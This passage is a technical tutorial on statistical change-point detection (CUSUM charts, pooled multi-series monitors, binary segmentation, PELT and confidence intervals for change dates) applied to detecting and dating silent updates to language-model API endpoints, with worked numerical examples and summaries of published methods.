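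- the average, multiplied by $\sqrt{200}$ to give it a standard deviation of 1;
- the largest of the 200 scores;
- the sum of their squares.

For a false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, the thresholds are 3.09, 4.42 and 267.5. The table gives the approximate chance of an alarm on a single day after different updates.

| Update (in standard deviations) | Average | Largest score | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
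| All 200 prompts worsen by 0.3 | 88% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| One prompt worsens by 5 | 0.3% | 72% | 3% |
| Ten prompts worsen by 2 | 5% | 8% | 12% |
| 100 worsen by 0.5, 100 improve by 0.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 23% |

A shift of 0.3 in every prompt raises the rescaled average by $0.3\sqrt{200}\approx4.2$, but it hardly affects the largest score. A shift of 5 in one prompt raises the rescaled average by only $5/\sqrt{200}\approx0.35$. The sum of squares is mediocre at detecting either shift, but it is the only one of the three with much chance of detecting an update that improves results on some prompts and worsens them on others.

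A user who doesn't know what to expect can chart all three. Tripling each chart's ARL is enough to keep the joint ARL from falling, and it adds about $2\log3\approx2.2$ days to a CUSUM chart's delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation.

These thresholds don't apply to single right-or-wrong answers, which are far from normally distributed. Monitoring right-or-wrong answers requires either several answers per prompt each day or the Bernoulli charts described earlier.

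### Pooling evidence over prompts and days

Yajun Mei's 2010 procedure runs a separate CUSUM chart on every series and alarms when the sum of the totals passes a threshold:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}W_n^{(j)}\ge a$$

Summing the CUSUM statistics of all the series takes little computation, and it doesn't require all the series to change on the same day. But the user has to specify the direction and size of the shift in each series, and unaffected series add noise to the sum.

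Yao Xie and David Siegmund (2013) reduced this noise by assuming that an update affects each series with a small probability $p_0$. Let $Z_{r}^{(j)}$ be the sum of the last $r$ scores of series $j$, divided by $\sqrt r$. Their statistic for increases is

$$\max_{r\le w}\ \sum_{j=1}^{p}\log\left(1-p_0+p_0\,e^{(\max(Z_{r}^{(j)},0))^2/2}\right)$$

where $w$ is the longest stretch of past data considered. For 200 series and $p_0=1/\sqrt{200}\approx0.07$, a series with $Z=1$ contributes 0.045 and one with $Z=4$ contributes 5.4, or about 120 times as much. In a plain sum of squares, the ratio would be 16. Hock Peng Chan proposed a variant with slightly different constants in 2017.

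The method of Chen, Wang and Samworth (2020), in *High-dimensional, multiscale online changepoint detection*, called ocd, needs no fixed window. After each new round it does the following:

1. Update a CUSUM chart for every series and for each of several shift sizes, in both directions. The largest total reveals a change concentrated in one series.
2. Take the last time each chart stood at zero as a candidate date for the change. Add up the scores of every other series since that date, and divide each sum by its standard deviation.
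3. Square these standardised sums and add them up. This reveals changes spread over many series.
4. Repeat step 3 using only the sums larger than about $\sqrt{2\log p}$, which is 3.3 for 200 series. This leaves out most unaffected series.
5. Alarm if any of the three statistics exceeds its threshold.

The computation per round doesn't grow with the length of the record. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 100 independent series with an ARL of 5,000 observations. They measured the size of a change by its total shift $\vartheta$, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts in the individual series. The table gives average delays, measured in observations.

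| Total shift | Series affected | Mei | Xie and Siegmund | Chan | ocd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 126 | 47 | 42 | 47 |
| 1 | 100 | 268 | 90 | 102 | 74 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 970 | 2,147 | 1,889 | 584 |
| 0.25 | 100 | 1,913 | 3,598 | 3,407 | 1,006 |

The two window methods did badly on small changes because they used only the last 200 observations, too few to accumulate enough evidence. A longer window would help but would take more computation. Mei's method was at a disadvantage because it requires the user to know each shift, and Chen and colleagues had to substitute one common value.

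Knowing the direction of the change helps more than any choice among these methods. If all 100 series moved by 0.1 in a known direction, their rescaled average would shift by one standard deviation, and an ordinary CUSUM chart with the same ARL would detect the shift in about 14 observations instead of 74. A user who is mainly worried about a general decline in accuracy should therefore include a chart of the plain average.

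*Change Point Detection and Localization in High-Dimensional Time Series* (2026) also avoids relying on a single window by combining comparisons over many time scales. This helps most when a change affects only a few series and reaches them at different times, as it might if a provider updated its filters one topic at a time.

### What the guarantees assume

Chen and colleagues prove that a slightly modified ocd has an ARL of at least the intended value, $\gamma$. With the thresholds from their theorem, the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ observations is also at most $m/(4\gamma)$. With daily rounds and $\gamma$ set to ten years, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is at most 2.5%. These thresholds are higher than necessary, so in practice Chen and colleagues set lower ones by simulation.

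The proofs assume independent, normally distributed scores and a known baseline. Errors in the baseline matter more here than in a single chart because the sum of squares adds them up across every series. If the baseline means are estimated from $n_0$ days, the sum in step 3 for $p$ series over $t$ days averages about $p(1+t/n_0)$ instead of $p$ when nothing has changed. With 200 prompts, a 100-day baseline and $t=10$, the excess is 20, which is one standard deviation of the statistic. At $t=40$ it is four standard deviations. A threshold simulated with known means would produce frequent false alarms, so the simulation has to draw a new artificial baseline for each run.

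Errors that all prompts share on a given day also violate the assumptions, because they look like a small change in every prompt. The user can estimate the correlations between prompts from the baseline and remove them, but this also removes part of any real change that follows the same pattern.

### The boundary between sparse and dense

Let $s$ be the number of series that change. Chen and colleagues prove that, for small changes and apart from logarithmic factors, the average delay of their method is at most of the order of

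$$\frac{\min(s,\sqrt p)}{\vartheta^2}$$

For a fixed total shift, the bound grows with the number of affected series up to about $\sqrt p$ (about 14 with 200 prompts) and then levels off.

Finished records have a similar boundary, which holds for every possible method. Haoyang Liu, Chao Gao and Richard Samworth derived the minimax rate, the smallest change that any test can reliably detect in the worst case. For a record of $n$ days with a change after day $\tau$, the quantity $\vartheta^2\,\tau(n-\tau)/n$ has to exceed a constant multiple of

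$$\begin{cases}s\log\!\left(\dfrac{e\,p\log\log(8n)}{s^2}\right)+\log\log(8n) & \text{if } s<\sqrt{p\log\log(8n)}\\[2ex]\sqrt{p\log\log(8n)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

For 200 prompts and a year of daily rounds, the boundary lies at about 20 affected prompts. If an update affects more than that, trying to identify them improves detection by at most a constant factor, so a sum of squares works about as well as any other method. A method that selects prompts can detect smaller changes when fewer are affected. The theory doesn't specify the constants, so 20 is only a rough guide, and the advantage of selecting prompts may be slight when, say, ten are affected.

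### Finding the direction of a change

If the user knew which prompts an update affects, and by how much, the best single score would weight each prompt in proportion to its shift. For example, if five of the 200 prompts shift by one standard deviation, the equally weighted average of all 200 moves by 0.35 of its own standard deviations, while the average of those five moves by $\sqrt5\approx2.24$ of its own. To first order, the detection delay is inversely proportional to the square of the shift, so averaging only those five prompts detects the update about 40 times faster.

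Tengyao Wang and Richard Samworth's *inspect* method (2018) estimates the weights from a complete record. For each prompt and each candidate date, it computes a scaled difference between the mean scores before and after that date. With one change and no noise, every prompt's differences would follow the same pattern over the candidate dates, multiplied by that prompt's shift. *Inspect* shrinks small differences towards zero, finds the weights that best fit a common pattern, and uses them to combine the 200 series into one. An ordinary one-series method then estimates the date of the change.

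Using the same data to choose the weights and test for a change exaggerates the evidence, because the weights also fit the noise. Estimating the weights from odd-numbered days and searching for a change in even-numbered days avoids this, but leaves only half the data for each step. A user can also reuse weights from an earlier update to monitor for similar ones, though the next update may not affect the same prompts.

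### Kernels and embeddings

An embedding model converts each open-ended answer into a vector of several hundred numbers or more, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Applying the likelihood-ratio CUSUM to these vectors would require their probability density before and after the change. *Changepoint detection for high-dimensional time series with missing data* (2012) warns that such a density can't be estimated accurately in many dimensions, so delays and false-alarm rates get worse as dimensions are added. Even a normal distribution for 200 correlated scores has 20,100 variances and covariances. A covariance matrix estimated from 100 days of scores can't be inverted, so the fitted distribution has no density.

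A kernel CUSUM doesn't need a density. It uses a similarity $k(x,y)$ between two answers, such as $e^{-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2}$ for embedding vectors. In the version that Thomas Flynn and Shinjae Yoo proposed in 2019, each step draws two stored baseline answers $x,x'$, collects two new answers $y,y'$ and computes

$$v=k(x,x')+k(y,y')-k(x,y')-k(x',y)$$

The average of $v$ is the MMD, the distance that Model Equality Testing uses. The chart accumulates $v$ as usual, $S_t=\max(0,\,S_{t-1}+v_t-c)$, where $c$ is a small constant that pulls the total back to zero while nothing changes.

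In the earlier example, where a model that always answered "A" starts answering "A" and "B" equally often, $v$ is 2 when both new answers are "B" and 0 otherwise, so three steps in four add no evidence. Comparing larger groups of answers makes better use of the data but takes more computation.

If the scale $\sigma$ is much too small, all answers look equally different, and if it is much too large, they all look the same. The user should fix $\sigma$ on baseline data, set the threshold with null runs, and compare only answers to the same prompt. The embedding model must also stay fixed, like a model used for grading.

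### A learned score for hallucination onset

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) compared a fitted density with learned scores on a related problem, in which the change point is the first token of a hallucination within a single answer. A hallucination was a passage that human annotators had marked as unsupported. Of the 2,700 test answers, 943 contained one. Each token had 33 features, such as its logprob and measures of whether a source text supported the claim. All the detectors had an ARL of 100 tokens.

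A CUSUM chart that modelled the 33 features as independent normal variables took about 41 tokens to detect a hallucination. A small recurrent neural network, trained on labelled tokens, took 11 to 13. These figures cover only the hallucinations that each detector caught, and the network caught less than a third. If each miss is counted as the longest possible delay, the detectors' average delays were 56 to 66 tokens.

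Most of the improvement came from a better score for each token. A logistic regression that judged tokens one at a time took 31 tokens, and a nonlinear classifier that also ignored their order took 18. Accumulating the nonlinear classifier's scores in a CUSUM chart reduced this to 13.

Under the fitted normal model, the features carry about 3.5 nats of evidence per token, enough for a delay of 1.3 tokens by Lorden's formula. Only 0.4 nats came from a shift in the means, and the rest came from changes in spread. A multivariate chart designed to detect a mean shift in any direction caught just 2% of the hallucinations when applied to the raw features. The procedures for many series described above also test for shifts in the mean, so they would have the same weakness if an update mainly made answers more variable. Charting the squared deviations as extra series is one way to detect such updates.

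The learned score needed examples from after the change, which a user waiting for the next silent update doesn't have. The user could instead train a score on open-weight models they have altered themselves, as in the TinyChange benchmark, but that score might be poor at detecting updates unlike those alterations.

### One behaviour moves and another stays

Combining measures into a single score can hide information, as data from summer 2026 illustrate. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked models about moral dilemmas while varying the question's wording and the order of the possible answers. One measure captured how strongly the printed order swayed the model, and another captured how inconsistently it answered when "approve" in the question became "oppose". Both range from −1 to 1, where zero means no bias.

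Huang took matched readings of Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August, seven weeks apart, with reasoning switched off. The order effect shrank by about half, from −0.176 to −0.091, while the approve-oppose effect was −0.273 both times. Over the same period, the model began refusing two dilemmas about animals and stopped producing reasoning text at the "low" setting. Huang found no announcement of these changes and could not identify their cause. Anthropic's documentation says that the model's identifier refers to a fixed snapshot of the weights, but that the serving software can change, with minor differences in output.

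The size of the fall is uncertain because it is estimated from 11 matched groups of questions, though two larger comparisons showed falls of 41% to 48%. Identical prompts sent to two other Claude models two to four weeks apart got the same answer at least 97.5% of the time, which suggests that ordinary variation over weeks can be small. The exact match in the second measure is probably partly luck, since sampling answers would usually change the measure at least slightly.

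Averaging the two measures would have halved the visible change. If two independent measures are equally noisy and one shifts by a standard deviation, a CUSUM chart of their average with an ARL of 938 days takes about 18 days to detect the shift, even when tuned to the smaller shift in the average. Two separate charts with the same joint ARL take 11.7 days.

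## Finding past updates with binary segmentation

Binary segmentation compares parts of a finished record with each other, so unlike a CUSUM chart, it doesn't need a baseline period. Scott and Knott used the idea in 1974 to sort averages into groups. In 1981 Vostrikova proved that the method finds the right number of changes in a time series if that number stays fixed as the record grows.

### The CUSUM contrast

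Take the scores from day $s$ to day $e$ and a candidate split after day $b$. The CUSUM contrast is the difference between the mean scores before and after the split, scaled by the lengths of the two parts:

$$C_{s,b,e}=\sqrt{\frac{(b-s+1)(e-b)}{e-s+1}}\;\left|\bar X_{s:b}-\bar X_{b+1:e}\right|$$

If the scores are independent and normal with standard deviation 1 and nothing has changed, the scaled difference at any given split follows a standard normal distribution. Its square is the amount by which the sum of squared errors falls when each side of the split gets its own mean instead of sharing one.

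A one-standard-deviation shift in the middle of 100 days has an expected contrast of 5 (ignoring the absolute value, here and below). The same shift five days before the end has an expected contrast of only 2.2, so recent updates are hard to find.

### The algorithm on a short series

Binary segmentation repeats one search on ever smaller parts of the record:

1. Compute the contrast for every possible split of the segment and take the largest.
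2. If it is below a threshold, report no change in this segment and stop.
3. Otherwise, record the split as a change point and return to step 1 for each of the two parts.

The textbook series from the section on CUSUM charts has twelve values, and its mean rises after the seventh. The contrasts are:

| Split after observation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
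| Contrast | 2.87 | 1.78 | 1.89 | 0.91 | 1.89 | 2.33 | 2.53 | 1.94 | 1.38 | 0.77 | 0.67 |

A common threshold, explained below, is 2.23 for twelve values. The largest contrast exceeds it but is in the wrong place, after observation 1. That value happens to be very low (−1.96), and the method has no baseline to show that the values after it are normal. A minimum segment length of two, set in advance, rules out this split. The largest remaining contrast is 2.53, after observation 7, which is the correct place. Within the two resulting segments, no permitted split has a contrast above 0.9, so the algorithm stops with one change point.

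### Setting the threshold

When nothing has changed, the contrast at one fixed split exceeds 1.96 only 5% of the time. But the algorithm picks the largest of the 99 contrasts in a 100-day record, which exceeds 1.96 about half the time. *Change-Point Problems* (2011) points out that the usual chi-square theory for likelihood ratios doesn't cover this search, because the date of a change is not a continuous parameter.

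A widely used threshold is $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $n$ is the length of the record. When $n$ is large, the largest of $n$ independent normal values rarely exceeds it. For standardised scores, the threshold is 3.03 for 100 days and 3.44 for a year. At 100 days, the chance of a false first split is roughly 5%.

A permutation threshold avoids the assumption of normal noise. The user shuffles the scores many times, records the largest contrast each time, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of these contrasts exceed. The scores must be independent, or the user has to shuffle in blocks. A real shift raises this threshold because shuffling spreads it over the whole series as extra noise. A shift of two standard deviations halfway through doubles the variance and raises the threshold by about 41%. The expected contrast of that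 shift is 10, so the method would still find it easily.

*Nonparametric Detection of Multiple Location-Scale Change Points via Wild Binary Segmentation* (2021) notes that if nothing has changed, the threshold for the first split controls the chance of any false split. This is because the algorithm stops unless that split passes. After splitting the record at a real change, it also tests the segments on either side. A record with three real changes ends up in four segments, and if each has an independent 5% chance of a false split, the chance of at least one is about 19%.

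Errors in the dates add to this. Suppose the algorithm places a one-standard-deviation shift on day 65 instead of day 60. The earlier segment then ends with five days of the new model. A second split at the true date has an expected contrast of 2.1, so a little noise can make the algorithm report the same update twice. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* (2026) prevents this by excluding the neighbourhood of each change already found.

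### An update that the provider rolls back

Many silent updates are temporary. Anthropic, for example, fixed its 2025 faults. After such a fix, an endpoint's scores return to their old level, and binary segmentation can miss the whole episode.

Suppose that a 100-day record has a shift of one standard deviation on days 41 to 60 only. A split after day 40 compares a mean of 0 with a mean of 1/3, because the 20 bad days make up a third of the remaining 60. Its expected contrast is

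$$\sqrt{\frac{40\times60}{100}}\times\frac13\approx1.6$$

The split after day 60 does equally well, and every other split does worse. The threshold is 3.03, and noise raises one of these two contrasts above it about 16% of the time, so the algorithm usually stops at the first step and reports no change.

The evidence is much stronger in a shorter stretch. Within days 1 to 60, the split after day 40 compares 40 normal days with 20 bad ones, so its expected contrast is $\sqrt{40\times20/60}\approx3.7$. Once the algorithm had split the record after day 40, it would also find the end of the episode easily, because the expected contrast within days 41 to 100 is again 3.7.

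Fryzlewicz (2014), in *Wild binary segmentation for multiple change-point detection*, gives an example in which the method also points to the wrong location. His series of 300 values has three changes, at 130, 150 and 170, which partly cancel each other. The contrast over the whole series peaks near 100, far from all three changes, while the contrast over values 101 to 200 clearly shows the middle one. Without noise, the largest contrast would always fall on a true change, but opposing shifts can make that peak so low that noise hides it.

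### Wild binary segmentation

Fryzlewicz's remedy is to search many shorter intervals as well:

1. Draw a large number of intervals at random from the record. He recommends 5,000 for up to a few thousand observations.
2. Find the largest contrast within each interval.
3. Take the largest of these. If it exceeds the threshold, record its split as a change point.
4. Discard every interval that contains the new change point, and return to step 3 with the rest.

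In the rollback example, an interval close to days 1 to 60 reveals the start of the episode, and one close to days 41 to 100 reveals its end.

The wider search creates more chances of a false split, because a 100-day record has 99 possible splits but 166,650 combinations of an interval and a split within it. A Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about $\sqrt{6\log n}$, or 5.3 for 100 days, and the search would then almost always miss the rolled-back update. This threshold is too cautious because overlapping intervals give similar contrasts. Yao showed in 1988 that in a long unchanged series, standardised sums over all possible intervals rarely exceed a value only slightly above $\sqrt{2\log n}$.

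In *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem*, Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz (2024) say the best constant for series of ordinary length is still an open question. They consider $\sqrt{2\log n}$ too low in practice and 1.3 times that value too high, although Fryzlewicz had made the lower value the default because of his simulations. For 100 days the higher threshold is 3.95, which the best split in the rollback example would pass only about 38% of the time.

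Simulation can set a threshold for the actual length of the record. *Two-Sample and Change-Point Inference for Non-Euclidean Valued Time Series* (2023) does this for a related test. It simulates many normally distributed series with no change, finds the largest statistic over all the random intervals in each series, and uses the 95% quantile of those maximums as the threshold.

Random intervals are hardly necessary for a daily monitor, because a computer can quickly check every interval. There are only 4,950 intervals in 100 days, fewer than the recommended 5,000 draws, and a year has 66,430, with about 8 million splits in total. Random intervals are more useful for an hourly record, since a year of it has more than 100 billion splits.

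### Seeded intervals

For long records, *Seeded Binary Segmentation* (Kovács, Li and colleagues, 2020) replaces the random intervals with a fixed, overlapping grid. In its simplest version, the first layer is the whole record. The second has three intervals of half the length, which for 100 days are days 1–50, 26–75 and 51–100. The third has seven intervals of a quarter of the length, and so on. The recommended version shrinks the intervals by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer instead of 2.

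Most of the intervals are short, so their total length grows only slightly faster than the record. For a year of hourly scores, the total is at most about 1.4 million, however many changes there are. The results are also reproducible. Kovács, Li and Bühlmann (2020), in *Seeded intervals and noise level estimation in change point detection*, warn that a later version of wild binary segmentation, which draws new intervals after every split, can report quite different numbers of changes when run twice on the same noisy data. A user who wants to confront a provider with the result is better off with a method that gives the same answer every time.

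On short records the grid can be too coarse. In the rollback example, none of the recommended seeded intervals matches days 1 to 60 well, and the best expected contrast is 2.8 instead of 3.7. With only 100 scores, searching all the intervals is better.

### Narrowest over threshold

Wild binary segmentation picks the interval with the largest contrast, which may contain several changes. *Narrowest-Over-Threshold Change-point Detection* (Baranowski, Chen and Fryzlewicz, 2016) changes only this step, picking the shortest interval whose contrast exceeds the threshold. That interval is likely to contain exactly one change. The method records the interval's best split and repeats the search on either side.

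This matters more when a score declines gradually. Baranowski and colleagues describe a line that rises until observation 350, stays level until 650 and then falls. The best fit with a single bend puts it at 500, where the slope doesn't change, so both binary segmentation and wild binary segmentation can fail even without noise. The narrowest-over-threshold rule works here when used with a contrast designed for bends instead of jumps.

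Kovács and colleagues point out that raising the threshold under this rule usually removes change points but can also add some, because a different interval becomes the shortest one to pass. Two similar thresholds can therefore give noticeably different histories. With the largest-contrast rule, raising the threshold can only remove change points.

### The penalised optimum

All the methods so far fix one change point at a time and never reconsider it. The alternative is to compare complete histories. For change points $\tau_1<\dots<\tau_K$, with $\tau_0=0$ and $\tau_{K+1}=n$, the user minimises

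$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{j=0}^{K}\ \sum_{t=\tau_j+1}^{\tau_{j+1}}\left(X_t-\bar X_{\tau_j+1:\tau_{j+1}}\right)^2+\lambda K$$

over both the number of changes and their dates. The first term measures how badly the segment means fit the scores, and $\lambda$ is the price of each extra change. The Schwarz criterion sets $\lambda=2\log n$. Since an extra split reduces the first term by its squared contrast, it pays for itself exactly when its contrast exceeds $\sqrt{2\log n}$. The Akaike criterion charges only 4 per change, equivalent to a threshold of 2, and often reports far too many.

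A year of daily scores has $2^{364}$ possible histories, but a recursion finds the best one. Let $F(t)$ be the lowest cost for the first $t$ days, and let $\mathrm{cost}(k,t)$ be the scaled squared error of a single segment from day $k+1$ to day $t$. If the last change before day $t$ came after day $k$, the best history up to day $k$ must be part of the solution, so

$$F(t)=\min_{0\le k<t}\bigl[F(k)+\mathrm{cost}(k,t)+\lambda\bigr],\qquad F(0)=-\lambda$$

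PELT (pruned exact linear time), which Killick, Fearnhead and Eckley published in 2012, speeds this up without changing the answer. If the bracket for some $k$ exceeds the smallest bracket by more than $\lambda$, placing a new change at day $t$ will always give a lower total than keeping $k$ as the last change, whatever scores come later, so PELT can drop $k$ permanently. When changes occur regularly, the computing time grows in proportion to the length of the record. With few changes it can grow with the square of the length, which is still manageable for daily scores.

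In the rollback example, the two correct change points reduce the squared error by 16, plus about 2 from fitting noise. The penalty for two changes is $4\log100=18.4$, so PELT has a roughly even chance of reporting both. Wild binary segmentation with a threshold of 3.03 is more likely to find them, but that threshold also allows more false splits. If the shift were 1.25 standard deviations, the 16 would rise to 25 and PELT would usually report both changes.

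### When the number of changes is right

The theory gives conditions under which a method's probability of finding the correct number of changes approaches 1 as the record grows. These conditions depend on the smallest shift, $\delta$ (in standard deviations), and the shortest spacing between changes, $\Delta$ (in days).

Wang, Yu and Rinaldo (2018), in *Univariate Mean Change Point Detection*, proved that no method can reliably locate all the changes if $\delta^2\Delta$ is below $\log n$. If this limit held exactly for a year of daily scores, a shift of one standard deviation would have to last about six days and a shift of half a standard deviation about 24. The methods themselves need more than this minimum:

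| Method | Condition for the right number of changes |
|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | for shifts of fixed size, $\Delta$ must grow faster than $n^{3/4}$ |
| Wild binary segmentation | $\delta^2\Delta$ at least a large multiple of $\log n$ (slightly more if $\Delta$ grows in proportion to $n$), and no interval much longer than $\Delta$ |
| Narrowest over threshold, with random or seeded intervals | $\delta^2\Delta$ at least a large multiple of $\log n$ |
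| Penalised optimum | $\delta^2\Delta$ at least a large multiple of $(\log n)^{1+\xi}$ for some $\xi>0$, and $\lambda$ a suitable multiple of $\log n$ |

The first condition is much stricter than the others. If the record is 16 times as long, binary segmentation needs more than eight times the spacing, while the other methods need only slightly more.

Fryzlewicz's original theorem for wild binary segmentation didn't restrict the length of the intervals, but Wang and colleagues found critical errors in the proof. Their corrected version requires the user to know roughly how close together the changes are. Kovács and colleagues attribute this weakness to always choosing the largest contrast, and they prove their guarantee for seeded intervals with the narrowest-over-threshold rule. In their simulations, however, the largest-contrast rule often performed at least as well, so its weaker theoretical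 guarantee is a weak reason to avoid it.

These theorems assume that shifts are sudden and that the noise is independent, with a constant, known size, and they don't supply usable constants. They also require every change to be large enough to detect. If a provider makes one obvious update and several tiny ones, no method can be expected to count them all. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz suggest using such results as a minimum standard for a method and a way to compare methods. For 100 days of scores, a simulation with shifts of realistic size is more informative than these theorems.

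### When the noise level is wrong

The threshold is a multiple of $\sigma$, which the user usually has to estimate from the same record. The ordinary standard deviation is a poor choice because real shifts inflate it. A common alternative uses the changes from one day to the next:

$$\hat\sigma=\frac{\operatorname{median}|X_{t+1}-X_t|}{0.954}$$

An update affects only one of these differences, so the median barely changes. If updates are very frequent, the estimate becomes too high and the method misses changes. For that case, Kovács, Li and Bühlmann compare differences over one day with differences over two. Each jump appears once in the first set and twice in the second. Doubling the variance of the first set and subtracting the variance of the second therefore cancels the jumps.

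Underestimating the noise is the greater danger for an endpoint with few updates. If $\hat\sigma$ is 20% too low, the threshold for 100 days drops from 3.03 to 2.43 true standard deviations. The chance of a false first split rises from roughly 5% to about 25%, and every later segment is also more likely to split.

Positive correlation between days causes this error and makes it worse. With a correlation of 0.3 from one day to the next, successive scores resemble each other, so $\hat\sigma$ is only 0.84. But averages over long segments vary as if the standard deviation were 1.36, the square root of the long-run variance. The threshold of 3.03 then works like one of 1.86. A false contrast above the threshold becomes about 26 times as likely at a single fixed split between two long segments.

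Using the long-run standard deviation in the threshold corrects this, if the user can estimate it well. *Multiple change point detection under serial dependence* (Cho and Fryzlewicz, 2020) describes a method that searches for candidate change points without relying on this estimate. It ranks the contrasts from wild binary segmentation by size and looks for large gaps between them, since real changes should produce larger contrasts than noise does. Each gap gives a candidate set of change points. The method then chooses between these sets with a Schwarz criterion that fits an autoregressive model to the noise at the same time.

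In one of their simulations with correlated noise, this method found the right number of changes in 87% of runs. A version without the gap step did so in only 18% of runs, and in three quarters of runs it reported at least three changes too many. In another simulation, the full method found the right number in only 32% of runs. A count of past updates from a strongly correlated series is therefore unreliable unless the shifts are large.

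### Segmenting many series together

Binary segmentation can also combine the 200 prompts of the running example, if each has its own graded daily score. Adding up the contrasts of all the prompts at each split works badly when an update affects only a few. Sparsified binary segmentation, which Cho and Fryzlewicz proposed in 2015, adds up only the contrasts above a preliminary threshold:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{p}C^{(j)}_{s,b,e}\;\mathbf 1\!\left\{C^{(j)}_{s,b,e}>\pi\right\}$$

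Here $C^{(j)}$ is the contrast of prompt $j$, $p$ is the number of prompts and $\pi$ is the preliminary threshold. The split with the largest sum becomes a change point, and the search continues on both sides as usual.

Suppose five of 200 independent prompts shift by one standard deviation halfway through 100 days. At the correct split, they raise the plain sum by about 21, which is only 2.5 times the sum's standard deviation. With $\pi=3$, nearly all the unaffected prompts drop out of the sum, and the five affected ones raise it by about ten times its standard deviation.

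If all the prompts moved only slightly, few contrasts would pass $\pi$ and the method could miss the update. *High-Dimensional Change Point Analysis for Temporally Dependent Data* therefore offers an adaptive procedure alongside ones based on the sum of squares and the largest single contrast. It applies them to correlated series over random intervals and picks the shortest significant interval.

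### Segmentation or a chart

A CUSUM chart is better for deciding each day whether to raise an alarm. In the rollback example, a chart with a known baseline would take about ten days to detect the shift, usually before the provider reversed it. Segmentation is more useful for questions about a completed period, such as how often an endpoint changed last year or whether an episode ended. It is also a sensible check before the user freezes a baseline, because an unnoticed update during the baseline days would distort every later score on the chart.

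The 5% chance of a false split applies to one analysis of one record, so rerunning segmentation every day to look for a new change raises it. Suppose the user starts on day 100 and repeats the analysis daily for a year, with the threshold $\sqrt{2\log n}$, where $n$ is the current length of the record. One of the splits tested each day compares the latest score with the average of all earlier ones. If the scores are normally distributed, these 365 comparisons are independent, and the chance that at least one passes the threshold is about 29%, which the other splits increase further.

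A minimum segment length rules out that split, but splits a few days before the end cause the same problem. Setting the threshold would require simulating the whole daily procedure on unchanged series, which turns segmentation into a sequential chart like the GLR chart. It is simpler to run a chart every day and run segmentation only on a few dates fixed in advance. With four analyses a year, setting each threshold to give a 1.25% chance of a false alarm keeps the chance of any false alarm in an unchanged year to at most 5%.

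## How precisely an update can be dated

Binary segmentation and related methods return a date for each update they find. With daily scores and a shift of one standard deviation, the 95% interval for that date extends about 11 days on either side. A longer record gives stronger evidence that an update happened but hardly narrows the interval.

### Why a longer record doesn't help

Suppose a change occurred after either day 60 or day 65. The two dates imply different levels only for days 61 to 65, so only those five scores can distinguish between them. Scores from the other days help to estimate the levels before and after the change, but the user soon knows those levels well enough.

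Let $\delta$ be the size of the shift and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the daily scores. A date that is $m$ days off lowers the log-likelihood by $m\delta^2/2\sigma^2$ on average, and noise makes this loss vary with a standard deviation of $\delta\sqrt m/\sigma$. The average loss exceeds the noise only when $m$ is more than $4\sigma^2/\delta^2$, which is four days for a shift of one standard deviation and 16 days for a shift of half a standard deviation.

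No method can do much better. *A review on minimax rates in change point detection and localisation* (2020) gives a lower bound on the expected error that is also of order $\sigma^2/\delta^2$, whatever the length of the record. Bai (1993), in *Least squares estimation of a shift in linear processes*, proved that the split with the largest CUSUM contrast achieves this order. For shifts that are small compared with the noise but still large enough to detect, the error of the estimated date $\hat\tau$ follows a known distribution in long records:

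$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sigma^2}\,(\hat\tau-\tau)\ \longrightarrow\ \arg\max_v\left\{W(v)-\tfrac12|v|\right\}$$

Here $W$ is a Brownian motion (a random walk in continuous time) that runs in both directions from the true date. The term $|v|/2$ is the average loss from a wrong date, and $W(v)$ is the noise that can offset this loss. Yao had found the same distribution for independent scores in 1987.

Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, ran a day-by-day simulation with a shift of one standard deviation. The estimated date was off by at most 7 observations in 90% of cases, 11 in 95% and 20 in 99%. For a shift of size $\delta$ in data with standard deviation $\sigma$, the 95% interval is therefore about $\pm11\sigma^2/\delta^2$ observations.

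| Shift (standard deviations) | Daily scores | Fortnightly scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±44 days | ±20 months |
| 1 | ±11 days | ±5 months |
| 1.13 (the routing fault) | ±9 days | ±4 months |
| 2 | ±3 days | ±6 weeks |

*Estimation Of A Change Point In Multiple Regression Models* (Bai, 1997) gives a slightly wider interval. It rounds the half-width down to a whole number and then adds one observation at each end, according to *Confidence Sets for the Date of a Single Break in Linear Time Series Regressions* (Elliott and Müller, 2004). The result is ±12 days for a shift of one standard deviation and ±3 days for a shift of two. The estimated date is exactly right about 28% of the time for the smaller shift and 64% for the larger one.

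Splitting the same calls into more frequent rounds doesn't date a small shift more precisely. With eight rounds of 25 calls a day instead of one round of 200, a shift of one standard deviation becomes a shift of 0.35 standard deviations per round. The interval is then ±88 rounds of three hours each, which is still ±11 days. More frequent rounds do help date an update large enough to detect in a single round, because the gap between rounds then limits the precision.

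### When the interval is too narrow

These intervals are less reliable for barely detectable shifts. Elliott and Müller calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains the true date (its coverage) when the change comes halfway through the record. Coverage depends on $\delta\sqrt n/\sigma$, where $n$ is the length of the record. It was 93% when this quantity was 12, 86% at 8, and 56% at 4. A standard test would detect a shift with a value of 8 about 95% of the time, so even an update that is easy to detect can have a misleading interval. For a shift of one standard deviation in a 100-day record, the value is 10 and coverage is roughly 90%.

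One cause is that the search for the best split tends to pick dates where noise exaggerates the shift, so the user divides by a $\delta^2$ that is too large.

In *Likelihood-ratio-based confidence sets for the timing of structural breaks*, Eo and Morley (2015) build a confidence set from every date that fits almost as well as the best one. For standardised scores, a date is in the 95% set if its squared contrast is within 7.35 of the largest. In their simulations with 500 observations and a shift of 1.06 standard deviations, these sets averaged 14 observations, compared with 23 for Bai's intervals, and both covered the true date 97% of the time. A set can have gaps, because two dates may fit well while those between them don't.

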